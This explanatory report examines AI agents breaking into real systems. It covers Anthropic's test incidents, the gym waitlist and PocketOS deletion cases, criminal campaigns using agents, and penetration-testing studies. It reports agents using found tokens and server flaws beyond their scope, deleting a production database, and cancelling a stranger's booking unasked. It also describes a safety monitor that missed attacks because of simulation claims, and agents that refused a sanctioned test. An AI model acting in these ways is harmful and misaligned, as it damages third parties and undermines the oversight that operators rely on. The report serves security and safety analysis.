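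Two of the cases in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* involved public data that agencies charge for. A local government's property map sent each visitor's browser a settings file containing working access tokens. Mythos 5 took the tokens from the file and queried the map's server directly. A state agency's public dashboard also gave every visitor a token. While a company researcher was using Mythos 5, the model used one of these tokens to query the agency's database without paying.

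It is debatable whether either case was a break-in. A token that a website sends to every visitor is not a secret, and a technically skilled person could have found it in a few minutes. Authorization was weak because the servers accepted the token as permission to get the data, without checking for payment. The agencies charged for access through the official route but left the other route open. This resembles TechRadar's case, in which an API token provided a way around a restricted connection.

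Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It then found a script on the university's server that would return any file on request, including the script's own code. In that code, the model found a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and it used the flaw to finish its calculations.

The false tip to Philadelphia police did not depend on a security weakness, since the form was meant for the public. According to Search Engine Journal, the police department's filters marked the message as spam when it arrived on 18 July, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September. The company considers the impact of all these cases minimal, but the department called the delay "unacceptable".

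### Operational failure or model behaviour

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developer intends. Anthropic argued that the prompt had told the models they were offline, and that security exercises often include realistic targets, so a model could reasonably mistake a real system for part of the exercise. No model had pursued a goal of its own. The newest of the three models, the research model, had stopped unprompted once it recognised that its target was real.

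The strongest objections have come from Anthropic itself. By 31 August, the company had described one failure of operational security and two of alignment in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. It now finds two kinds of misaligned behaviour in the incidents. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to complete its task even though this could do harm.

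Much of the evidence for this change comes from replays. Anthropic restarted a model from some point in the transcript, often after editing what the model had just seen, and counted how often it continued the attack. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the moment it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. The good behaviour that Anthropic had pointed to in July may therefore have been luck. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would still have had a 57% chance of continuing the attack 100 actions later. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

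Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly judged that it was dealing with real systems for only about 1% of its actions. In replays, adding stronger evidence just before the model committed to publishing the package raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet kept the model from publishing by its original route, and even then it searched for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

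The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 least well, because the model described the company's website as real in its reasoning. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable from the test network. The table shows how often the model acted against the company's system when Anthropic replayed the run with different additions.

| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or user data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned |
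|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A domain record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If that was the number, the domain record, which was further proof that the company existed, changed the total by only one replay, while the notice telling the model that it lacked permission cut the total by about two-thirds. But an owner could not rely on such a notice, since the model still read pages or data in a fifth of the replays.

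The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is closer to the July reading. It attributes the incidents to the misconfiguration, not to a model deciding to break out, and stresses that the models had false information about where they were. This correctly explains how strangers' systems became reachable, but not why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had described as real. Nor does it fit the early version of Opus 4.6, which never called the environment a simulation in its reasoning. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test that involved no misconfiguration; Anthropic notes that the model had internet access by design.

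Even so, simple changes to the tests had large effects, which supports part of the operational explanation. When Anthropic gave the research model a working command for ending a broken exercise and promised no penalty for using it, the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to leave eight times. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when it had just read a reminder of its scope, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. A clear scope and a way to give up would probably have prevented some of the harm. The drop from 90% to 40% suggests that stating the scope only once, at the start of a run lasting many hours, would have prevented less.

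The problem probably persists in newer models. When Anthropic replayed its models from the point where the research model had stopped, the best of them, Mythos 5.1, backed off in about 14% of attempts. At an earlier decision in the same run, Opus 5 backed off less often than the research model. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 both did better than Mythos 5 in most other comparisons, but they were continuing another model's work and might act differently if they started the task themselves.

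### How far the developers' accounts can be trusted

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were reporting on their own products and chose what to publish. Anthropic retracted its July interpretation, which is some reason to trust the later one. Its claim to have found everything is harder to assess. After the fourth incident turned up, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

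A reviewer of this kind can make the same mistake as the model it reviews. One of Anthropic's routine monitors, also built on a Claude model, flagged only around 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because references to a simulation in the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. A different system searched the 481 million transcripts, but this monitor's failure is a reason to treat the clean result with some caution.

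The incidents also do not show how often agents break into systems. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. The share of online agents that break in somewhere could be far higher. On the other hand, these models had instructions to hack something, and few agents in ordinary use do. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely outside security work. However, when it simulated software and data tasks that a model could not complete without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

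Both companies had switched off safeguards that their customers' models normally have, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic calculated afterwards that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three July incidents almost immediately, because the prompts openly described an attack exercise. A separate filter for its coding product, Claude Code, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the software and instructions it uses in its products could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise systems outside a test more than a hundredfold. If these estimates hold, break-ins like these should be much rarer among ordinary customers' agents, but the safeguards offer no protection against an agent whose operator has removed them.

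METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out an independent assessment of the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. METR has also agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The employees may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data.

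Security practitioners disagree about how much six people can check. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought it better than nothing but noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He argued that six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and that anything they didn't get to would go unexamined. His concern seems justified for the company as a whole, but less so for four incidents with complete transcripts.

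METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own agent tests found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outside party. But METR had itself been attacked. In March, someone stole one of its API keys and ran up a substantial bill, and in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed.

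## Break-ins in everyday use and criminal campaigns

The evidence from outside AI developers' laboratories is less complete. Nobody keeps a full archive of what people's agents do, so the known cases come from users who talked about them, companies that lost data, security vendors, and criminals who left their own servers open. In some cases an agent was doing ordinary work for an honest user, and in others people directed agents to break in.

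### A stranger's place on a waiting list

Andrew Bird wanted an agent to book him into popular gym classes, which filled up quickly. Bird is head of AI at the Australian company Affinda, according to Men's Fitness' *ai assistant hacked australian gym*. He used OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw is an open-source program that gives a language model tools and lets the user instruct it over WhatsApp. The Australian broadcaster ABC News published the story on 10 August 2026, but A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, relaying the BBC, dates the incident to April.

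The agent first discovered that it could book classes months before the gym meant to offer them. Later, Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that the booking API did not check whose reservation a user was cancelling. It had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Bird up to third.

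Bird told the agent to reverse the change, but it couldn't. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains why, which most coverage left out. The API refused requests to make a reservation or join a waiting list for somebody else, and only cancelling lacked this authorization check. The displaced member would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue.

The gym's software let a customer change a stranger's record because it did not check that the account sending the request was the one that held the reservation. An online shop that shows one customer another's order has the same kind of fault, though there the customer can only see the record. Bird had a genuine account, so stronger passwords would have made no difference. The harm was small. One person lost a place, and nobody appears to have told them why. Bird had the agent draft an email reporting the flaw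 to the software company, and he approved it. The company told ABC News that it does not discuss specific security matters, so the main evidence for the flaw is what the agent wrote to Bird.

Accounts differ on when the agent cancelled the reservation. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts it after Bird asked to move up, while The Next Web, citing ABC News, puts it before he had asked for anything. The security researcher Florian Roth objected that Bird had asked for first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get it, but if the agent had already cancelled the reservation, Bird's request cannot have prompted it. The agent's message fits either order. Bird's own post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, which he has since deleted, said only that the agent could cancel other members' reservations and did not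 describe the one it cancelled. In both versions, Bird never told the agent to remove anyone, and it did not ask him first.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) calls such behaviour specification gaming, which means finding a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention. It advises people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly where other users could be affected. This review would have helped here only if the agent had sought approval before testing the flaw. Jungco (2026) reports in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* that the agent later acknowledged it should have done a dry run, a rehearsal that changes nothing.

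### A token that could delete the live database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent that also ran on Claude Opus 4.6 caused a more damaging accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on, with a single request that took nine seconds. Jeremy Crane, the company's founder, described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X under the name lifeof_jer.

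The agent, Cursor, had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to Kaplan's *How a Long-Lived API Credential Let an AI Agent Delete Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential error, searched the files it could read for another key, and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to tell PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, to delete a storage volume. It later explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. But the volume held customers' bookings and vehicle records, and Railway kept each volume's backups inside the volume itself, so the deletion erased both.

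PocketOS had created the token for routine work on its web domains. In a copy of the post saved on Readwise, Crane writes that the company would never have stored the token if it had known the token could also delete production data. The most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Crane and Railway say the data has since been restored.

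Abdelwahab describes the same mechanism on Railway's own blog, explaining that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that the API treated the agent's request like one from any automated script. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API was immediate and final. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

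Authentication worked throughout, because the token was genuine. But the agent could read the token, which carried far more authority than work on domains requires. If the token had covered only domains, the deletion would have failed. A delay on deletions, or backups stored elsewhere, would have made the mistake easy to repair. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, while Abdelwahab stresses that Railway had already built safeguards, which the agent bypassed by using an old endpoint. Railway's decision to change that endpoint suggests that Crane's criticism of the company had some merit, although PocketOS left the token in the file.

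When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not explicitly requested. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible but false account of its motives. Anthropic had to retreat from its own claims about Claude's beliefs for a similar reason. The rule is more informative because, if the agent quoted it correctly, the agent deleted the volume despite an instruction that covered exactly this situation.

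Excess authority of this kind seems to be common. In a survey that Kaplan cites, 74% of organisations reported that agents often end up with more access than necessary. Kaplan's employer, Aembit, commissioned the survey from the Cloud Security Alliance and has an interest in a high figure because it sells products that control such access.

### Ten readings of one file

The coding assistant in TechRadar's case read a whole file of production passwords in ten sessions to get one token, but it did no known damage. TechRadar's article on the case, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026), adds that when the assistant could not find its configuration file, it collected all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs. These often include credentials, and in this case they included live passwords.

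Reading the file exposed every credential in it, because whatever an assistant reads becomes part of the text that the model processes, usually on another company's servers, and may remain in the session's logs. A cautious company would therefore replace all the credentials, even with no sign of misuse. Storing them separately would have let the assistant fetch the one token it needed without opening the rest.

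Udinmwen also notes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. An engineer who corrects the assistant on Monday may find it reading the whole file again on Wednesday, so a lasting fix has to change the file. The account rests on observations by NordLayer, a vendor that benefits when companies worry about what they cannot see. The situation is still plausible, because the PocketOS agent was in a similar one. It could read a powerful credential it did not need, and it had a reason to use that credential once it ran into an error.

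### Campaigns that people directed

Criminals and spies have used AI agents to attack companies since at least September 2025. That month, Anthropic first detected a campaign that used Claude against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*, the hackers used Claude to gather usernames and passwords from the targets' databases, which they then used to steal private data. Only a "small number" of the attacks succeeded.

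Anthropic reported that Claude got in by finding flaws in the targets' systems and writing its own code to exploit them. The stolen passwords were a further weakness because they gave the agents indirect access to systems beyond the database. If a password taken from a database works, either the owner did not hash it or the intruder cracked it.

A Russian-speaking extortion group called Aur0ra relied on credentials too. ČT24's *Ruští vyděrači obelhali agenta AI. Ten pro ně napadl několik firem*, relaying Reuters and the start-up Gambit Security, describes 28 conversations between the group and a Cursor agent from 8 April to 21 May 2026. The hackers asked for any administrator account and any working passwords. The agent carried out hundreds of malicious operations, including stealing login details and taking over valuable accounts. After breaking into an Argentine medicine distributor, it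 reported that the VPN, the company's private connection for remote users, had connected. One message in the logs contained a proposal to crack a set of hashes, a kind of guessing that a limit on failed logins cannot stop.

Aur0ra broke into at least seven companies, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German maker of garage doors and a Scottish agency that certifies helicopter landing decks. Reuters identified six of them, but none responded to its questions, so the losses are uncertain. At least one, the American company Bayou Title, appeared on the group's leak site, which usually means that hackers demanded a ransom and did not get it. The group evidently got in with working credentials, but it is unclear where they came from. If the VPN accepted a password alone, the missing safeguard was a second factor at login.

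The campaign that Snorre Fagerland of NorForge observed in October 2026 was much larger. Reuters reviewed the hacker's records itself and identified some of the more than 100 companies whose websites the agents had entered. NDTV, which carried the Reuters report, names the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Deere had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". SharkNinja said the hack had affected only a separate site with product support information, and Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by an outside vendor. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and many of the companies with breached websites may have lost little.

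Fagerland found about two dozen copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for coordinating agents, that other hackers were using and had left exposed on the internet. One of these hackers stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Arab 48's *مشغّل واحد استخدم وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي في اختراق سيبراني لأكثر من 100* (2026) reports that NorForge counted more than 1,100 attack projects on 14 control panels and estimated that about 10% of the tasks succeeded. NorForge cautioned that the groups had different targets and standards of success. The Chinese-speaking hacker had a similar success rate, at a little over 100 sites out of 1,200, or about 8%. The hackers could tolerate these low rates because each attempt cost little.

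Fagerland described only one of the break-ins in detail. The agents got in through a large company's public control panel by exploiting a subtle flaw in how it processed data, not by using a guessed password or a stolen key. Keeping the panel off the public internet would have blocked that route. The weakness used at the other companies is unknown, so the campaign is good evidence that agents can break into many websites cheaply, but it provides little evidence that weak passwords let them in.

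### Whether a careful agent would have avoided the harm

Honest users and criminals gave their agents very different instructions, so an improvement in an agent's behaviour would help more in some cases than in others.

| Case | Weakness | Could a careful agent have avoided the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Gym waiting list | No authorization check on cancellations | Yes, by asking Bird first |
| PocketOS | Exposed token with too much authority | Yes, by asking before using the token |
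| Configuration file | Many credentials in one readable file | Mostly, by reading only the entry it needed |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Software flaws, then usable credentials in databases | Only by refusing the work |
| Aur0ra | Working passwords, source unclear | Only by refusing the work |
| NorForge's campaign | Flaw in a public control panel in one case, otherwise unknown | Only by refusing the work |

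Four of the six cases, some with honest users and some with criminal ones, involved credentials that an agent could find or steal. None clearly involved password guessing, although Aur0ra's demand for working passwords may have led to some. The closest example is the attack on a European telecom company, in which the criminal's agent reported a database that still had default credentials. Longer passwords would not have protected the gym, PocketOS or the company with the configuration file, because in all three cases the agent already had legitimate access to something and that access extended too far.

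Users can try to make an agent more careful through instructions. The Next Web reports that Graham Barlow of TechRadar now ends his prompts by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. The PocketOS agent apparently had a similar rule and broke it, but in Anthropic's replays of one of its test incidents, an operator's note prohibiting access stopped the model every time. Two cases are too few to establish why the results differed, but the note may have worked because it applied to one particular system, whereas the PocketOS agent had to recognise that deleting what it took for a staging volume fell under a general rule.

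Refusal is even less dependable, because people who direct agents to attack can lie to them. Aur0ra told Cursor's agent that the work was part of a simulation, and the hackers in the 2025 campaign posed as employees of a legitimate security company. An agent can do little to check such a story, and one that rejected every such request would be useless to real security testers. Hackers can also switch models. The Chinese-speaking hacker appeared to use both Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek, although NorForge inferred this partly from the name of a program that ran the tasks. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, expects that AI providers and the users who try to get around their safeguards will keep adapting to each other.

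More careful agents would therefore mainly reduce accidents. Fixing the system protects against both accidental and deliberate misuse. An authorization check on cancellations would have stopped Bird's agent, as well as any member who wanted to empty the waiting list out of spite. Legal liability may eventually push operators to make such fixes. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC News that liability for the gym incident could fall on the user, the maker of the agent software, the developer of the model, or even the operator of the vulnerable system.

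### Which cases become public

Somebody noticed and then published each of these cases, and neither step is typical. Bird learned of the cancellation because his agent told him, and the news reports came four months after the incident. Crane's database vanished, which was hard to miss, and his post had more than 6.8 million views within days. If an agent reads a password file and does nothing with it, no one may find out unless a monitoring product is running.

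The criminal cases are also a biased sample. The NorForge and telecom campaigns came to light because the hackers had left their own systems exposed, and Gambit discovered Aur0ra through a server that the group had accidentally opened to the internet. Researchers are therefore seeing the careless criminals. Groups that protect their servers may be more skilled, or choose different targets and methods, and their number is unknown.

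Victims may also record an agent's break-in as a person's. In the survey that Kaplan cites, 68% of organisations said they could not clearly distinguish human from non-human activity on their systems. Such mistakes would make agents' break-ins look rarer than they are, while press interest makes them look more common. The Next Web cites *Wired*'s observation that most people have never used an agent and that agents' mishaps attract far more attention than their adoption. It also mentions Lawrence Bonk's suspicion, raised at Engadget, that stories of overreaching agents quietly advertise how well the technology works.

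There is also no count of all the tasks that agents complete without incident, so the published cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They can show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes how, but they leave out details that only the systems' owners could provide. The gym's software company, for example, could presumably check its logs for other cancellations of the same kind, but it has not said whether it found any.

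## Experiments with agents on real and simulated networks

Experiments can provide some of the information missing from published reports of break-ins, because researchers record failed attempts as well as successful ones and can test agents and people on the same machines.

### A working university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested both groups on the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 connected machines (hosts) in 12 blocks of addresses (subnets). Seven subnets were open to the internet and the other five required a VPN. The researchers did not add or remove any machines. The university actively maintained the network, scanning for vulnerabilities every month and setting deadlines for repairs.

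The human participants were ten penetration testers, professionals whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. Each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. Six existing agents attempted the same network, as did a new system called ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran ARTEMIS in two configurations. One used GPT-5 throughout, and the other rotated among five supervising models from several developers and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

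The mixed configuration made 11 submissions in the ten hours that counted, and the judges accepted nine (82%). It finished second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 configuration also made 11 submissions, but only six were valid, and it finished seventh. Most of the existing agents did poorly. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early and found nothing.

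The paper's abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 is for the GPT-5 configuration, which came seventh. The configuration that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 and $59 cover only the use of the models, not the research team member who watched the agents at all times or the person from the university's IT department who monitored the network. If an owner had to pay for that supervision too, the second-place configuration would have cost more than a professional.

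### Default passwords and missing logins

The appendix lists every finding by title, so readers can count how many involved default passwords, anonymous access or missing logins. The counts are approximate because some titles are ambiguous.

| Tester | Valid findings | Default password, anonymous access or missing login | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 2 | 111.4 |
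| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 5 to 7 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 3 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 3 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 0 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 19.4 |
| All ten professionals | 69 of 71 | at least 25 | |

The mixed configuration's five clear cases include a staff and student directory that anyone could read, management systems with a default password or no password, and a file server that allowed anonymous access and was already hosting malware. The two doubtful cases are a shared folder that the agent could write to and an environmental monitor with "unauthorized" access, which may have lacked a login.

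Basic weaknesses made up a smaller share of the professionals' findings, at least 36%, but all ten reported at least one basic weakness that the judges rated critical. Six found the factory password still in use on an iDRAC, a controller built into Dell servers that gives remote control of the whole machine. Monthly scans and repair deadlines had evidently not removed it. Installing updates does not change a default password, because the software is working as designed.

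Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped in under 20 minutes, but by then it had found a default password on a messaging system, a file server that allowed anonymous access, and the open directory. The appendix lists these findings under a different label, but their scores match Codex's total. An agent's lack of persistence therefore does little to protect a network with such weaknesses. CyAgent, a research agent, found none of them with either model and mostly reported outdated software, so the software around a model seems to matter a good deal. Each agent had only four to nine valid findings, so the shares in the table could easily have been different in another run.

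The judges also rejected some reports of open endpoints. Three of the GPT-5 configuration's invalid submissions concerned web applications built with Streamlit, a tool for turning data analysis into web pages. One application had a health endpoint that answered without a login. The appendix gives no reason for the rejections, but such endpoints often only confirm that a program is running. An agent that counts every unauthenticated reply as a vulnerability will produce a long list that someone has to sort through.

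ARTEMIS also reported some failed logins as successful. When the server returned the login page again with "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request, the agent concluded that a default password had worked. A person looking at the screen would have seen at once that the login had failed.

### How the scoring treats an easy way in

Penetration testers usually give priority to weaknesses that are easy to exploit. Lin and colleagues deliberately departed from this to reward technical skill. Each valid finding received

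D + E + W if the tester exploited it, or

D − 0.2E + W if the tester only confirmed it

where D is the difficulty of detecting the weakness and E the difficulty of exploiting it, both on a scale from 1 to 10, and W rises from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one.

Several professionals found Windows machines that anyone could control remotely without logging in. This flaw was critical but trivial to detect and exploit, so it earned 1 point for detection, 1 for exploitation and 8 for severity, a total of 10. A default iDRAC password earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14. A flaw in some printing software, which the judges rated one level less severe, would have earned a tester who exploited it 2 + 8 + 5 = 15, although an intruder would presumably prefer access to the Windows machines.

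W alone is the better measure of what an agent could do to an owner. Ranked by W, the top professional falls to fourth, with 44 points, and another rises from fourth to first, with 64. The mixed ARTEMIS configuration stays second, with 54, so its placing did not depend on the extra credit for difficulty.

Based on the published totals, the agent's score is exactly what it would have received if it had exploited seven of its findings and only confirmed the two hardest to exploit, outdated remote-login software and a flaw in the university's name servers. Other combinations would give the same total. If this one is right, default passwords, anonymous access and missing logins supplied between 52 and 78 of its 95.2 points, even though the scoring rule was designed to favour other things.

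### What the agent and the professionals missed

Eight of the ten professionals found the open Windows machines, but ARTEMIS did not. Users controlled the machines through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen in a web page, and ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces. It looked up known flaws in TinyPilot instead, reported two minor misconfigurations and moved on.

The professionals, however, gave up on an older iDRAC because its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to load the login page. Both ARTEMIS configurations got in by connecting from the command line, where they could ignore the warning. Obsolete equipment with a default password is still reachable, though it may look safe because people can no longer open it conveniently.

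The researchers then gave hints to the GPT-5 configuration about four weaknesses it had missed, including the TinyPilot access and a mail server that let anyone send properly signed messages. It found each weakness at least once. They concluded that it struggled to recognise weaknesses, not to exploit them. They ran only one trial at each hint level, so the results are weak evidence of which hints helped.

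The study's setup probably inflated all the testers' results, because the IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, and because every tester began with a student-level account. On the other hand, the testers had only ten hours for work that usually takes one to two weeks. The models also date from 2025, and several generations have followed them.

### A worm on a network of 33 machines

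A computer worm copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploited was enough to stop them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a worm that uses a language model to choose how to attack each machine. The test ran on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and small devices such as cameras and printers. The model had public weights and could run on one graphics processor, so no AI provider could have blocked the worm by refusing requests.

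In 15 runs of seven days each on a network of 33 machines, the worm correctly identified an average of 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (61.8%). The paper reports the share controlled as 73.8%, which is a percentage of the weaknesses identified rather than of all machines.

Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The result therefore shows how an agent spreads through a poorly defended network, but it is weak evidence of how one would spread where most machines are secure.

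The study's most useful lesson for owners is that a machine whose only fault is a reused password is as safe as the machine that stores the other copy. Guan and colleagues set up the network so that passwords recovered from three machines opened accounts on others. The worm recognised most of the credential weaknesses it met, but attacks that relied on credentials succeeded less than half the time, partly because the worm first had to find the right password on another machine.

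Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but new copies of the worm tried again where earlier ones had failed. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. Yet about 30% of the machines were still not under the worm's control after a week, so repeated attempts must have failed on some of them. Even on a machine running a notebook program that did not check who was connecting, only 13 of 27 attempts ended in full control. Most failures in the study came from malformed commands, and a stronger model would presumably make fewer of these errors.

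### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

Stronger models have since taken on longer attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a 32-step attack on a company, with each step depending on earlier ones. AISI says such work takes human experts many hours, days or weeks. The model starts with access to the network and has to work out how to proceed.

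In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of that model and for GPT-5.5. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on a much harder range.

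| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

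With ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be chance. The larger change since the university study is harder to attribute to chance. ARTEMIS's better configuration used the predecessor of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its sub-agents. AISI estimated that Sonnet 4.5, with a limit on how much text it could use, could complete security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes with 80% reliability. Under the same limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. Publicly downloadable models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in AISI's 2025 evaluations. AISI found in July that the lag had shortened, though it did not expect that result to predict how soon such models would match Mythos Preview.

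The Last Ones is an easy target by design, with no defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. An agent that sends thousands of requests on a monitored network may lose its access long before step 32.

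Zero Energy answers part of this objection. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections that many real companies lack, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. Nobody deliberately built an attack route into the range. The models started without login credentials and had to obtain the hashed password of an administrator in the research department. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

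A misconfigured router gave both models help that AISI had not intended. It let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". The error weakens the claim that they could have got in from outside. It also shows how easily a basic mistake survives in a network that specialists designed to be secure. Most companies' networks are older and larger, and have had less scrutiny.

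AISI still had no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion, and it had switched off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because the protection did not work well in the simulation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. Both cautions seem right, but the result is evidence against the idea that an agent will be helpless once the default passwords are gone.

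### Agents with orders to attack

In all of these experiments, researchers told the agents to break in, and AISI also disabled the Astra models' safeguards. The success rates measure what an agent can do under known conditions. They cannot be used to estimate how often an agent with an ordinary task would try to break in unasked. To estimate that, researchers would have to give agents everyday work, put an obstacle in the way and count how many go around it, as Anthropic did in simulated software and data tasks.

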